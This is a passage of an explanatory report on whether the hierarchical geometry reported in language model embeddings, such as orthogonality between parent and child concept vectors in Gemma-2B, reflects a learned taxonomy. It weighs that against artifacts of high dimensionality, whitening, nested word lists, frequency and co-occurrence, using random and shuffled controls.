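# Frequency, co-occurrence and dimensionality as rival explanations for taxonomic geometry in language models

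## What does it mean to say that a language model's geometry contains a taxonomy?

A taxonomy is a classification in which each category falls under a broader one, as birds fall under animals and animals under organisms. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next piece of a text without being given a taxonomy. In the process, they come to represent each word as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Several research groups have reported that the arrangement of these points matches a taxonomy. Other researchers doubt that this shows the model has learned one, because high dimension, the method of measurement and word statistics can all produce similar patterns.

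### "Is-a" relations and WordNet

Linguists call the more general word of an "is-a" pair the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym. Animal is a hypernym of bird, and bird is a hyponym of animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, work with a small example of seven words:

- organism
  - plant
    - flower
    - tree
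  - animal
    - bird
    - fish

Tree distance is the number of "is-a" links on the shortest path between two words. Bird and animal are one link apart. Bird and fish are two apart, up to animal and down again. Bird and tree are four apart, since the path runs through animal, organism and plant. (The word "tree" is, unluckily, both an entry in the diagram and the name for this kind of diagram.)

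Most studies take their taxonomy from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller and his group built at Princeton. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one sense of a word (Miller, 1995). Pointers link each noun synset to its hypernym, so sugar maple leads to maple, maple to tree, and tree to plant. In 1995, WordNet held more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses.

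WordNet is less tidy than the seven-word example. A synset usually has one hypernym, but some have several, so the full graph is not strictly a tree. Nava and Wyart made it one by choosing, for each synset, the parent that put it deepest below the root. They then removed words outside their list and reconnected the links around the gaps. A different rule for choosing parents would have given different tree distances. WordNet's levels also differ from everyday ones. Its subcategories of animal include chordate and invertebrate, so *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which much of the later work responds to, uses its own lists of mammals, birds and fish for its illustrations. About 17% of WordNet's words have more than one sense. Miller's example is "leaf", which can mean part of a plant, a sheet of paper or the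 hinged section of a table. A model's vocabulary has one stored vector for all three senses.

### Words as vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google that both Park and colleagues and Nava and Wyart measured, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents each as a vector of 2,048 numbers. The embedding is the vector that the model uses when a token comes in. The layers of the network then turn embeddings into hidden states, which change with the surrounding text. After the last layer one vector, h(x), stands for the whole text x so far, and the model compares it with the unembedding v(y) of every token y in order to score y as the next output:

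P(y | x) = exp(h(x) · v(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · v(y′)), with the sum over all tokens y′.

The dot in this formula is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. A token gets a high probability when its unembedding points in roughly the same direction as h(x). The arrangement of the unembeddings therefore directly affects what the model outputs, which is one reason to look for a taxonomy there.

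Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it does not depend on length. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and 0 for vectors that are orthogonal (at right angles).

Raw vectors make angles hard to interpret. The whole vocabulary may sit off to one side of the origin, and it may spread much further in some directions than in others. Centring removes the offset by subtracting the mean vector of the vocabulary. Whitening then rescales the result:

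g(y) = Cov^(−1/2) (v(y) − mean)

Cov is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how much the coordinates vary together. Multiplying the vectors by Cov^(−1/2) divides each main direction of spread by its standard deviation, so that the vectors spread equally in every direction. This can greatly change the cosine similarity between two words. Suppose two words, measured from the mean, sit at (10, 1) and (10, −1), in a vocabulary that spreads ten times as far along the first coordinate as along the second. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate by ten moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), where their cosine similarity is 0.

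Multiplying the unembeddings by any invertible matrix, and h(x) by the matching inverse, leaves every dot product unchanged. Subtracting one fixed vector from all the unembeddings shifts every token's score by the same amount, which cancels when the scores are normalised into probabilities. The probabilities alone therefore don't determine which angles are right, and researchers have to choose. Park and colleagues choose whitening because it approximates an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the sex of a person and the language of a text, are orthogonal. They count every token once when computing the mean and covariance, so a token that hardly ever occurs has as much weight as "the".

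A category such as animal also needs a vector. One candidate is the vector of the word "animal". Park and colleagues instead list every vocabulary word that falls under the animal synset, including "dog" and "cats", and estimate a single concept vector from the whole list. This vector should have about the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product near zero with other words. Every word on the list for mammal is also on the list for animal, regardless of what the vectors look like.

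### Four claims under one name

An idealised layout can illustrate the claims. It uses seven arrows of length 1, e0 to e6, all at right angles to one another. Organism is at e0, and every other word is at its parent's position plus one new arrow. Animal is then e0 + e1 and plant is e0 + e2. Bird is e0 + e1 + e3 and fish is e0 + e1 + e4. Flower is e0 + e2 + e5 and tree is e0 + e2 + e6.

In this layout the step from animal to bird is e3, which is orthogonal to animal's own vector. The orthogonality claim is that the vector from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent's vector, so the cosine between (child − parent) and parent is near 0. Park and colleagues make this claim for concept vectors in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. They derive it from the requirement that adding the animal vector to h(x) should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds.

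The distance claim is that closeness in the space tracks closeness in the tree. In the idealised layout, squared distance tracks tree distance exactly, at 1 between bird and animal, 2 between bird and fish, and 4 between bird and tree. Cosine similarity falls in the same order, from 0.82 to 0.67 to 0.33. Park and colleagues test the claim directly by comparing the cosines between concept vectors with the path lengths in WordNet.

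Other researchers test it with a probe, a small model trained to read a property out of a network's vectors. Hewitt and Manning designed the usual one in 2019 to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, and *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) gives its formula. The probe uses a matrix B to transform the vectors, and B is fitted so that the squared distance between two transformed words is as close as possible to their distance in the tree. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) apply this method to more than 35,000 entries for WordNet nouns, with tree distance as the target and a B that maps hidden states into 200 dimensions. Their score is the rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones on words left out of the fitting. A good score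 supports the claim that some linear transformation of the space reflects the tree. This is a weaker claim than a direct match would support, because the space as a whole may not reflect the tree.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) make a related claim in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They estimate linear maps from the hidden state of a child, such as Osaka, to that of its parent, Japan, with a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and each subject area. These maps do not involve tree distance.

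Park and colleagues also represent a category, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, as the polytope whose corners are its members' concept vectors. For categories they call natural, they prove that this polytope must be a simplex, a shape with one dimension fewer than it has corners, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four. Together with orthogonality, this result describes the geometry of the whole taxonomy. The simplex of kinds of animal is orthogonal to the animal vector, and each kind of animal can have its own simplex.

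Lastly, the centre claim is that general words lie near the middle of the space and specific words further out. It is often paired with the stronger claim that the space is hyperbolic. In hyperbolic geometry, room grows exponentially with distance from a centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth, so a tree fits with little distortion if its root is at the centre. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes abstract, frequent tokens near the origin and rarer, specific ones further away. *HELM* (2025) reports negative curvature among token embeddings and uses it to argue for models built in hyperbolic space.

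One test of tree-likeness takes any four points and splits them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways. For each split, it adds the distances within the two pairs, and δ is half the gap between the largest sum and the next largest. With distances measured along a taxonomic tree, the sums for bird, fish, flower and tree are 4, 8 and 8, so δ is 0, as it is for any four points in any tree. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give a δ of about 0.41. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to the hidden states of the tokens in a prompt, which is evidence more about running text than about the "is-a" structure of a vocabulary. Park and colleagues write that they find no connection to hyperbolic geometry in language models.

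The idealised layout satisfies all four claims, but other layouts can satisfy some and not others. Adding the same large vector to every word preserves all distances but destroys the right angles and the ordering from the centre. Making the step from animal to bird ten times as long as the step from animal to fish preserves orthogonality but breaks the match with tree distance. Exact orthogonality does, however, put general concept vectors nearer the origin, because when a child's step is orthogonal to its parent, Pythagoras' theorem makes the child's vector longer than the parent's. Papers that make the centre claim usually mean the vectors of individual tokens, though, and this implication does not apply to those.

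### Rival explanations and the controls that address them

A confound is a factor that varies along with the supposed cause and could produce the same result without it. Frequency can confound generality, because many general words are also common. If "animal" lies nearer the centre than "flounder", either property could be the reason. Comparing "organism" with "bird" helps separate these explanations, because "organism" is more general but much rarer.

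One rival explanation is that the geometry comes partly from high dimensionality and the measuring procedure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in a space with many dimensions, so a cosine near 0 may be weak evidence about meaning. The procedure can also add structure. Overlapping word lists tie a child's concept vector to its parent's, and a probe with enough parameters may fit a tree that the vectors do not contain. If this explanation is right, some of the reported geometry would also appear in a model that had learned nothing.

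Co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other in text, is another rival explanation. Nava and Wyart divide each pair's observed co-occurrence rate by the rate expected by chance from the two words' separate frequencies. They find that, by this measure, words close together in WordNet co-occur more than distant ones. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more than with "organism". Older methods such as word2vec build word vectors from this kind of information. One can object that co-occurrence is not really a rival explanation, since people write about birds and animals together partly because birds are animals. The dispute is then about what the model represents beyond co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart argue that the geometry need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchy.

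Word frequency alone can also shape vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier findings that frequent tokens have much shorter embeddings than rare ones, which bears directly on the centre claim. In word vectors trained in hyperbolic space, *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018) found common words such as numbers and quantifiers near the origin. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports that in BERT, an older language model, frequency also influences cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between vectors.

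Researchers separate these explanations by means of controls, comparison baselines that repeat an analysis after removing one ingredient.

| Control | What it destroys | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random-vector: the same analysis on random vectors or on an untrained model | Everything that training put into the vectors | The number of dimensions, the word lists with their set inclusion, and the measuring procedure; an untrained model also keeps the architecture and any tokens that two words share |
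| Shuffled-vocabulary: a random permutation of which word owns which vector | Every link between a vector and its word's meaning, frequency or company in text | The exact cloud of vectors, hence the same mean and covariance; category sizes; set inclusion |
| Random-parent: each child paired with a category that is not its parent | The "is-a" link within the pair and, with it, the set inclusion | The real vectors and the real concept vectors |
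| Shuffled-tree: the same probe trained on a taxonomy with scrambled labels or links | The agreement between the target distances and the words' meanings | The real vectors and the probe's size and training; with scrambled labels, also the shape of the tree |
| Co-occurrence baseline: the same analysis on vectors built only from counts of nearby words | Whatever a language model learns beyond those counts, such as word order and longer context | The pairwise statistics of the text, the word lists and the measuring procedure |

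Papers use different names for these controls. Nava and Wyart's "shuffled-label" baseline is a shuffled-vocabulary control, and their "shuffled-parent" baseline is a random-parent control. Park and colleagues run both controls on Gemma's unembeddings, while Orhan and colleagues use untrained networks as their random baseline.

Two of the controls each remove more than one property. Shuffling the vocabulary removes frequency and co-occurrence along with meaning, so a gap between real and shuffled vectors shows that it matters which word has which vector, but not whether meaning, frequency or co-occurrence is responsible. Using a random parent removes both the "is-a" link and the set inclusion, so a gap there could come from either.

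## How much of the reported orthogonality would random vectors also show?

Park and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal language model and then check two real models against it. Their critics claim that the measurements would look much the same in a model with no taxonomy in it, not that the theorem is false. Judging that claim requires calculating what random vectors would produce. Calculations below that carry no author's name are unpublished and were made for this report from the definitions.

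### The theorem

The theorem starts from steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal state to change its output. When the vectors g(y) are whitened and h(x) is rescaled to match, adding a vector u to h(x) changes the log-odds between two tokens y1 and y0 (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by u · (g(y1) − g(y0)) for any text x.

Park and colleagues require that steering towards animal not change the odds between mammals and birds. This rule covers every contrast within the category, such as "dog" against "cat", so the animal vector must have the same dot product with every animal word. By the same reasoning, it has one common dot product with all non-animal words, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. Park and colleagues then choose the vector's length so that its dot product with any animal word equals its squared length.

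If such vectors exist, four relations follow, which make up their Theorem 8:

- (a) The orthogonality claim holds: animal ⊥ (bird − animal).
- (b) A parent is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children, as in animal ⊥ (bird − mammal).
- (c) The difference between two parents is orthogonal to the difference between two children of one of them, as in (animal − plant) ⊥ (bird − mammal).
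- (d) Successive steps down the tree are orthogonal, as in (animal − organism) ⊥ (bird − animal).

The proof of (a) uses the vector bird − animal. This vector has the same positive dot product with every bird, the same negative dot product with every other animal, and a dot product of zero with everything else. Adding it therefore shifts the odds between birds and other animals. Adding the animal vector must not change odds within the animal category, so the two vectors are orthogonal under the inner product that Park and colleagues choose. Applying (a) to bird and to mammal and subtracting gives (b). The proof of (d) also uses (a), which implies that the squared length of each step is the difference between the squared lengths of the two vectors it connects. The squared lengths of the steps from organism to animal and from animal to bird therefore add up to that of the step from organism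 to bird, so the two steps are at right angles by Pythagoras' theorem.

All of this holds only if the vectors exist. Park and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate ones, whose dot products scatter a little around the two target values.

### How they estimate a concept vector

The estimator is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction that separates groups of points while keeping each group tight. For a category w, let m be the mean of the whitened vectors of the words on its list, and let Cov(w) be the covariance matrix of those vectors. The estimate is

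u = Cov(w)† m / |Cov(w)† m|

concept vector = (u · m) u

The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the inverse of a matrix that may not have one. The first line turns the mean away from directions in which the category's words vary most, and the second line sets the length. Suppose a category in two dimensions has its mean at (1, 1), and its words have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The estimate is about (0.29, 1.18), which points mostly along the second axis, where the words vary less.

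Park and colleagues add plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms to the words under each synset. They keep a synset only if at least 50 of its words are in Gemma's vocabulary, which leaves 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. Fifty points are too few to determine a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows, so they use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the measured matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. Strong shrinkage moves the estimate towards the plain mean m. Park and colleagues prefer their estimator because the plain mean scatters the dot products more widely around their targets, but they also describe the two as similar and use the mean in their theoretical analysis of the estimator. The calculations below also use the plain mean.

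The second line of the formula makes the average dot product between the concept vector and the words on its list equal the vector's squared length. Checking that average on the same words used for the estimate therefore cannot reveal a mismatch.

### Random directions in 2,048 dimensions

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If the space is rotated so that the first direction lies along an axis, the cosine is one coordinate of the second vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation is about 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, and about 0.016 for LLaMA-3-8B, which has 4,096. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a simulation with about 8,000 dimensions in which 99.9%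 of random pairs had cosines within 0.036 of zero, which matches the 3.29 standard deviations expected from the formula.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues rely heavily on this fact in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), an ICLR blog post. They call the orthogonality results trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and argue that a cosine would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√d to count as evidence.

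High dimension alone gives only half of the theorem, however. Suppose the vectors for animal, bird, mammal, plant and organism were five independent random vectors of equal length. Relations (b) and (c) would hold up to about 0.022, because the vectors they compare have no ingredient in common. Relation (a) would fail, with a cosine near −0.71, because the dot product of animal with (bird − animal) is animal · bird, which is close to zero, minus the squared length of animal. Relation (d) would fail for the same reason, with a cosine near −0.5.

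Park and colleagues report that (a) holds in Gemma but breaks when they substitute a random parent, so they are right that the near-orthogonality of random vectors does not explain the result. Something has to tie the child's vector to the parent's, and it could be meaning or the overlapping word lists.

### What whitening guarantees

Whitening adds a constraint that holds for any model, trained or not. Its derivation is short and comes from neither side of the dispute.

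Stack the k whitened token vectors as the rows of a matrix X with d columns. Zero mean and unit variance in every direction mean that XᵀX = k·I, where I is the d × d identity matrix. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every token with every token, and the sum of its squared entries is

Σ (g(y) · g(y′))² = trace((XXᵀ)²) = trace((XᵀX)²) = k²d

Training does not affect this total, k²d. The sum of the squared lengths of the vectors, trace(XᵀX), is likewise always kd. Dividing k²d by (kd)² gives 1/d, which is exactly the average squared cosine over all pairs of tokens when each pair is weighted by the product of its two squared lengths. The typical cosine in Gemma-2B after whitening is therefore 0.022, the same as for random vectors. When all the vectors have the same length, 1/d is also the lowest average squared cosine possible for k vectors in d dimensions.

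Golechha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. They argue that whitening could then make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. (With centring this is only approximately true, because centred vectors sum to zero and so cannot all be orthogonal. Six of them would have pairwise cosines of −0.2. The relations in Theorem 8 still hold, since every pair has the same cosine.) They also object that the definition behind the inner product, from an earlier paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, requires independent concepts to be orthogonal but doesn't limit how many other pairs are.

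Raw token embeddings can be much further from orthogonal than random vectors. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in dozens of open models and recorded the mean plus two standard deviations. For random vectors in d dimensions, this figure would be 2/√d. Llama 3 8B is fairly close to random, at 0.059 against 0.031. Gemma 2 2B has 0.35 against 0.04, Llama 3.2 1B has 0.28 against 0.04, and Gemma 7B reaches 0.999, an outlier that Guha does not explain. Most models with high values use a single matrix for both embeddings and unembeddings. When the value is high, whitening removes much of the alignment that training produced, so the near-orthogonality of the whitened vocabulary comes from the whitening.

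The total k²d doesn't determine how the alignment is distributed across pairs, though. Guha finds that the most similar pairs of raw embeddings include variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". After whitening, such pairs can still have large cosines so long as the remaining pairs have slightly smaller ones, and 256,000 tokens give tens of billions of pairs over which to spread the difference. A taxonomy could exist entirely in these exceptions. Because whitening makes orthogonality the default, a large cosine between two related categories would be more informative than a right angle between two unrelated ones, which carries almost no information.

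A further experiment by Park and colleagues fits this account. When they centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them and estimated the concept vectors again, relation (a) no longer held. They take this as support for their choice of inner product, but there is also a purely statistical reason to expect it. Without whitening, random vectors from the cloud have cosines of typical size √trace(Cov²)/trace(Cov), which exceeds 1/√d whenever the variance is uneven across directions. If ten of the 2,048 directions carried half the variance, the typical cosine would be about 0.16 instead of 0.022. Relation (a) would then look noisy even for vectors that appear to satisfy it after whitening. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, since real differences between categories could also distort the unwhitened angles.

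### Nested word lists

Park and colleagues themselves show how overlapping lists can produce relation (a). Their illustration uses two meaningless categories, a child {dog, sandwich, running} and a parent {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. They assume that each word has an independent random vector with squared length close to d, and that each concept vector is the plain mean of its words' vectors.

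If the parent list has N words, the parent's squared length is about d/N. The dot product of parent and child is also about d/N, because each child word appears once in the parent's mean, with weight 1/N, and its dot products with all the other words are close to zero. So parent · (child − parent) ≈ d/N − d/N = 0.

More generally, the expected dot product of the means of two nested lists of random words is d divided by the size of the larger list, and for lists with no words in common it is zero. All four relations follow from this rule. In (d), for example, the four terms in the product of (animal − organism) and (bird − animal) cancel in pairs. If the random vectors are normally distributed, parent and (child − parent) are also statistically independent, so the cosine between them varies around zero with the same spread of 0.022.

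The rule also holds on average for lists of random words in any vocabulary with zero mean, including Gemma's after training. It also implies that the parent and child vectors are similar. If the child has n of the parent's N words, their cosine is about √(n/N), or 0.5 for a child with a quarter of the parent's words.

A stronger statement holds for averages, and it needs no randomness at all. Suppose that the children divide the parent's list among themselves, with each word going to exactly one child. The parent's mean p is then the average of the children's means c, weighted by the sizes n of their lists. It follows that

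Σ (n/N) p · (c − p) = p · (p − p) = 0

The identity, which is not from the published papers, holds for any vectors, whether trained or untrained, whitened or raw. A report that relation (a) holds on average across the children of a category, using plain means and complete lists, would therefore also be true of random vectors.

The identity does not make relation (a) hold for each child separately. Suppose a category has two equally large children with means at (3, 0) and (1, 0). The parent is at (2, 0), and the two products are +2 and −2. They average to zero, but each step is parallel to the parent's vector, not perpendicular to it, and steering along that vector would favour the first child over the second. So only the individual values could count as evidence. The identity also holds only roughly for Park and colleagues' data. Their estimator is not exactly the mean, and in WordNet the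 children's lists sometimes overlap or fail to cover the parent's, because small synsets drop out and some words belong directly to the parent.

### A made-up hierarchy

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has no connection with language. Its vocabulary is six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". The bleggs have three subtypes: a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

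The forum version of the example represents a category by the sum of its tokens' vectors, so blegg = a + b + c and lant = a. Relation (b) holds, since blegg · (lant − nant) = 1 − 1 = 0, and so does (c). The forum version also lists relation (a) as holding, but it does not, because blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1 − 3 = −2. If a category is instead represented by the mean of its tokens' vectors, blegg is (a + b + c)/3 and the product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so relation (a) holds.

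Replacing the sum with the mean repairs the slip. Park and colleagues require the vector's dot product with each of its words to equal its squared length. The sum has a dot product of 1 with a and a squared length of 3, while the mean has 1/3 for both. With that correction, the example shows that all of Theorem 8 can hold exactly for a made-up taxonomy, provided that the token vectors are orthogonal. In a real model they are only nearly orthogonal, so the relations hold up to errors of about 1/√d.

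### Nonsense categories and untrained models

Golechha and colleagues also ran the published code on inputs where they expected no such geometry. In one test, they had ChatGPT produce five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words. In another, they kept the animal lists but replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones. In both tests, plots like those of Park and colleagues showed the same right angles and simplices.

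A list of random words would also look like a convincing category on these plots. In a list of 100 random words, each word's vector makes up one hundredth of the list's mean. Its squared length is about 2,048, so its dot product with the mean is about 20.5. The mean has a length of about √20.5, or 4.5, so the listed words land around 4.5 along its direction, give or take 1. The rest of the vocabulary lands around 0, also give or take 1. The hundred words therefore form a separate cluster, although they have nothing in common except being on the list. Park and colleagues plotted the same animal words that they used to estimate the vectors, so we cannot use their plots to distinguish a learned category from a random one.

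Their steering test has the same weakness. They add the normalised vector for plant-to-animal to the model's state, and the log-odds of animal words over plant words rise by 5.13 on average (standard deviation 1.17). The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words change by −0.06 (standard deviation 1.22). As they note, the change is the same for every text and equals a dot product between the added vector and the difference of two unembeddings. The test is therefore another measurement of the geometry rather than a check on the model's behaviour, and the words measured are again the words that produced the vector.

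With random vectors and 200 words on each parent list, the same procedure would give about 4.5 for the parent contrast and about 0 for the child contrast, each with a standard deviation of about 1.4. But the reported contrast between scientists and contestants moves by 14.4. Random lists with the minimum of 50 words would give only about 9, if their vectors have typical lengths, so these words seem to share something beyond being on the same list.

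Such plots don't include a test on words left out of the estimate. If the list of words were random, those left out would fall back to 0. Park and colleagues added these tests, along with shuffled vocabularies, in a revised version of their paper.

### Joy and sadness

For the third test, Golechha and colleagues had ChatGPT list words for six emotions. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier write-up of these experiments, gives "mirth", "thrill" and "bliss" as examples for joy, and "dejection", "anguish" and "melancholy" for sadness. Because joy and sadness are opposites, Golechha and colleagues expected their vectors to point in roughly opposite directions, but the plot appeared to show them at right angles. They concluded that a transformation that makes opposites orthogonal is a poor tool for studying models, since one could no longer steer towards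 sadness by steering away from joy.

Park replied that the plot did not show this, because its axes came from the vectors for sadness and for all emotions together, and nobody had estimated a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the critics' lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.2246, and the cosine between sadness and (sadness − joy) was 0.6818.

Park is right on the narrow point that the two vectors are not orthogonal, since their cosine of 0.2246 is about ten times the 0.022 expected from random directions. The second number is less informative because two unrelated random vectors of equal length would give 0.71, for the same reason that relation (a) fails for independent vectors.

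The positive cosine is also expected under Park and colleagues' theory. Joy and sadness are both emotions, so each vector should contain the emotion vector plus its own refinement. In correspondence with the critics, Park and colleagues added that some texts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two vectors need not be opposed. Any opposition should show up after subtracting the parent, between (joy − emotion) and (sadness − emotion). Some of that opposition would arise whatever the words are. If six equally large lists divide up a parent's list, and the six refinements have equal lengths, the cosines between refinements must average −0.2.

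ChatGPT's lists overlap, with "displeasure" and "disdain" appearing under both anger and disgust. Shared words pull two categories' vectors together, so if joy and sadness share any, part of the 0.2246 comes from them. Golechha and colleagues also still worried about what the inner product means for steering. The correction doesn't address the nonsense categories, which do not depend on what anyone expects of emotions.

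### Simplices

Park and colleagues' proof that a natural category forms a simplex assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to the category's members. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no direction along it would make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammal and bird. If they form a triangle, the direction at right angles to the side joining mammal and bird does this. The argument extends step by step to larger categories.

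The prediction that a category's vectors form a simplex is very weak. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points form a simplex with probability 1. Park and colleagues use {dog, sandwich, running} as an example of an unnatural category, but its three vectors would also form a triangle.

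Golechha and colleagues make a related argument about convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, such as the filled-in triangle between three points. With fewer categories than dimensions, the hull is flat in at least one direction, as a triangle is in ordinary space, so a further random vector has probability zero of landing inside it. For cases with more categories than dimensions, they cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi that a random point is unlikely to fall inside until there are about 2¹⁰²⁴/2048 categories, a 305-digit number. We should therefore expect the hull for one set of concepts to avoid the vectors of all the others even if the vectors are random.

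Park replied that the simplex was not the main point. He wrote that the contribution was to give concept vectors a definite length, from which polytopes follow naturally, and that the prediction to test is that the words of each category gather at the corners. In practice they are somewhat dispersed. Checking for this clustering is a better test than checking the shape, but by the arithmetic above, random lists also produce clusters at the corners when the plotted words are the ones used to define those corners.

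A reader repeated the nonsense test with tokens drawn directly from Gemma's vocabulary, in case ChatGPT's choices were not random enough, and also got simplices. In this one informal replication, the random clusters lay nearer to the centre than the animal clusters did, which suggests measuring the length of each category's mean vector. The mean of N random word vectors has a length of about √(d/N), and the mean should be longer for a category whose words really resemble one another. That resemblance need not be taxonomic, however, and Nava and Wyart attribute the approximate orthogonality to co-occurrence.

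### What whitening costs

Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening makes too many things orthogonal. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), a study with a different purpose, provides separate evidence that whitening discards information about meaning. It compared language models with a survey in which 1,750 people rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. The comparison used 301 words and 28 scales. For each scale, the researchers averaged the embedding differences across ten pairs of antonyms, then scored every word by its cosine with the resulting direction.

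The scores from Google's Gemma 3 models correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. After whitening, the average correlation fell by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the drop to relationships between scales in people's judgments. People tend to rate soft things as kind, for instance, and the directions for such scales are partly aligned in the raw embeddings. Whitening weakens this alignment. Many pairs of scales in Gemma-3-12B had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, far above the 0.016 for random directions in that model, and the pattern of cosines correlated at 0.76 with the pattern in the survey.

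They accept that whitening reduces the side effects of steering, which was Park and colleagues' reason for using it. When they pushed a word's embedding along one scale in the raw space, the model's judgements on other scales also shifted, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the scales. Whitening therefore gives cleaner steering but a weaker match to human judgements. The 28 scales are contrasts between adjectives, and the study used input embeddings, so the 20% loss there does not show how much "is-a" structure, if any, whitening removes from the unembeddings.

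## Does the orthogonality survive when the words are shuffled?

In the early plots by Park and colleagues, a learned category looked no different from a random list of words. Kiho Park, the first author, agreed in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the published version of his paper adds several. The trained vectors pass all of the new tests, while shuffled vectors fail most of them. But some of those failures follow from how the tests work, and random vectors unrelated to language would fail in the same way.

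Park and colleagues test all 593 noun and 364 verb categories in Gemma-2B, and only nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. They use only tokens that begin with a space, because the model generates whole words with those. If a WordNet category has a single child, they merge the two, and if it has several parents, they use one of them. For the tests on unseen words, they estimate each category's concept vector from a random 70% of its words and hold out the other 30%.

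### Words left out of the estimate

The basic measurement is a score for each word, its dot product with the concept vector divided by the vector's squared length:

score(y) = g(y) · v / |v|²

If the animal vector v is what the theory requires, every animal word scores 1 and every other word scores 0. The words used to estimate v average 1 by construction, so the held-out words are needed to test the prediction. In Gemma, the held-out animal words average close to 1, and words drawn at random from the vocabulary score close to 0. The result also holds for most verb categories and for most noun categories in LLaMA-3. When Park and colleagues shuffle the vocabulary, so that each category is assigned a random set of vectors, the held-out words also score close to 0.

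Formulas in this section without an author's name use plain means and do not come from the published papers. For shuffled vectors, the score of a single held-out word has a standard deviation of about √(N/d), where N is the number of words in the estimate and d is the number of dimensions. In Gemma that is 0.13 for 35 words and 0.41 for 350. A longer list also has more held-out words to average over, which cancels this increase, so the average in Gemma has a standard deviation of about 0.034 for any list size. An average near 1 is therefore about thirty standard deviations from chance, which is strong evidence that the lists are not arbitrary. The nonsense categories that looked convincing in the plots should fail this test.

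A score near 1 does not require the words to be very similar to one another, however. Suppose all vectors have the same length and any two words in the category have a cosine of ρ on average. The expected held-out score is then

h = Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 350 words and ρ = 0.03, h is 0.92. A cosine of 0.03 is barely larger than the 0.022 typical of two random directions in Gemma, but random cosines average out to zero, while these are consistently positive. With 35 words and the same ρ, h is only 0.52. Large categories can therefore pass with a faint common component, but small categories need a stronger one.

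The word lists may also make the test easier than it looks. They include plurals and capitalised forms, and a random split can put "cats" in the estimate and "cat" among the held-out words. Such variants have similar vectors whether or not the model groups cats with dogs. Shuffling also breaks the link between variants, so comparing with the shuffled control does not isolate their contribution. As a rough bound, if every word had four forms with pairwise cosines of 0.5, and different words had nothing in common, the held-out score would be 0.51. Even identical vectors for all four forms would give only 0.68. Variants alone probably cannot explain scores near 1, but they could account for a good part of the score in small categories. Keeping all the forms of a word on the same side of the split would remove the problem.

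### Siblings and parents

If bird and mammal are each the animal vector plus a refinement, their concept vectors should have a clearly positive cosine. Park and colleagues test this with heatmaps of all pairs of noun categories. One shows closeness in WordNet, measured as 1/(1 + tree distance), and the others show the cosines between concept vectors for the real and the shuffled vocabulary. The cosines for the real vocabulary follow the WordNet pattern and are high for parent-child pairs and for siblings. An enlarged heatmap shows 15 categories under animal, including "bird", "carnivore", "ungulate", "domestic animal" and "young".

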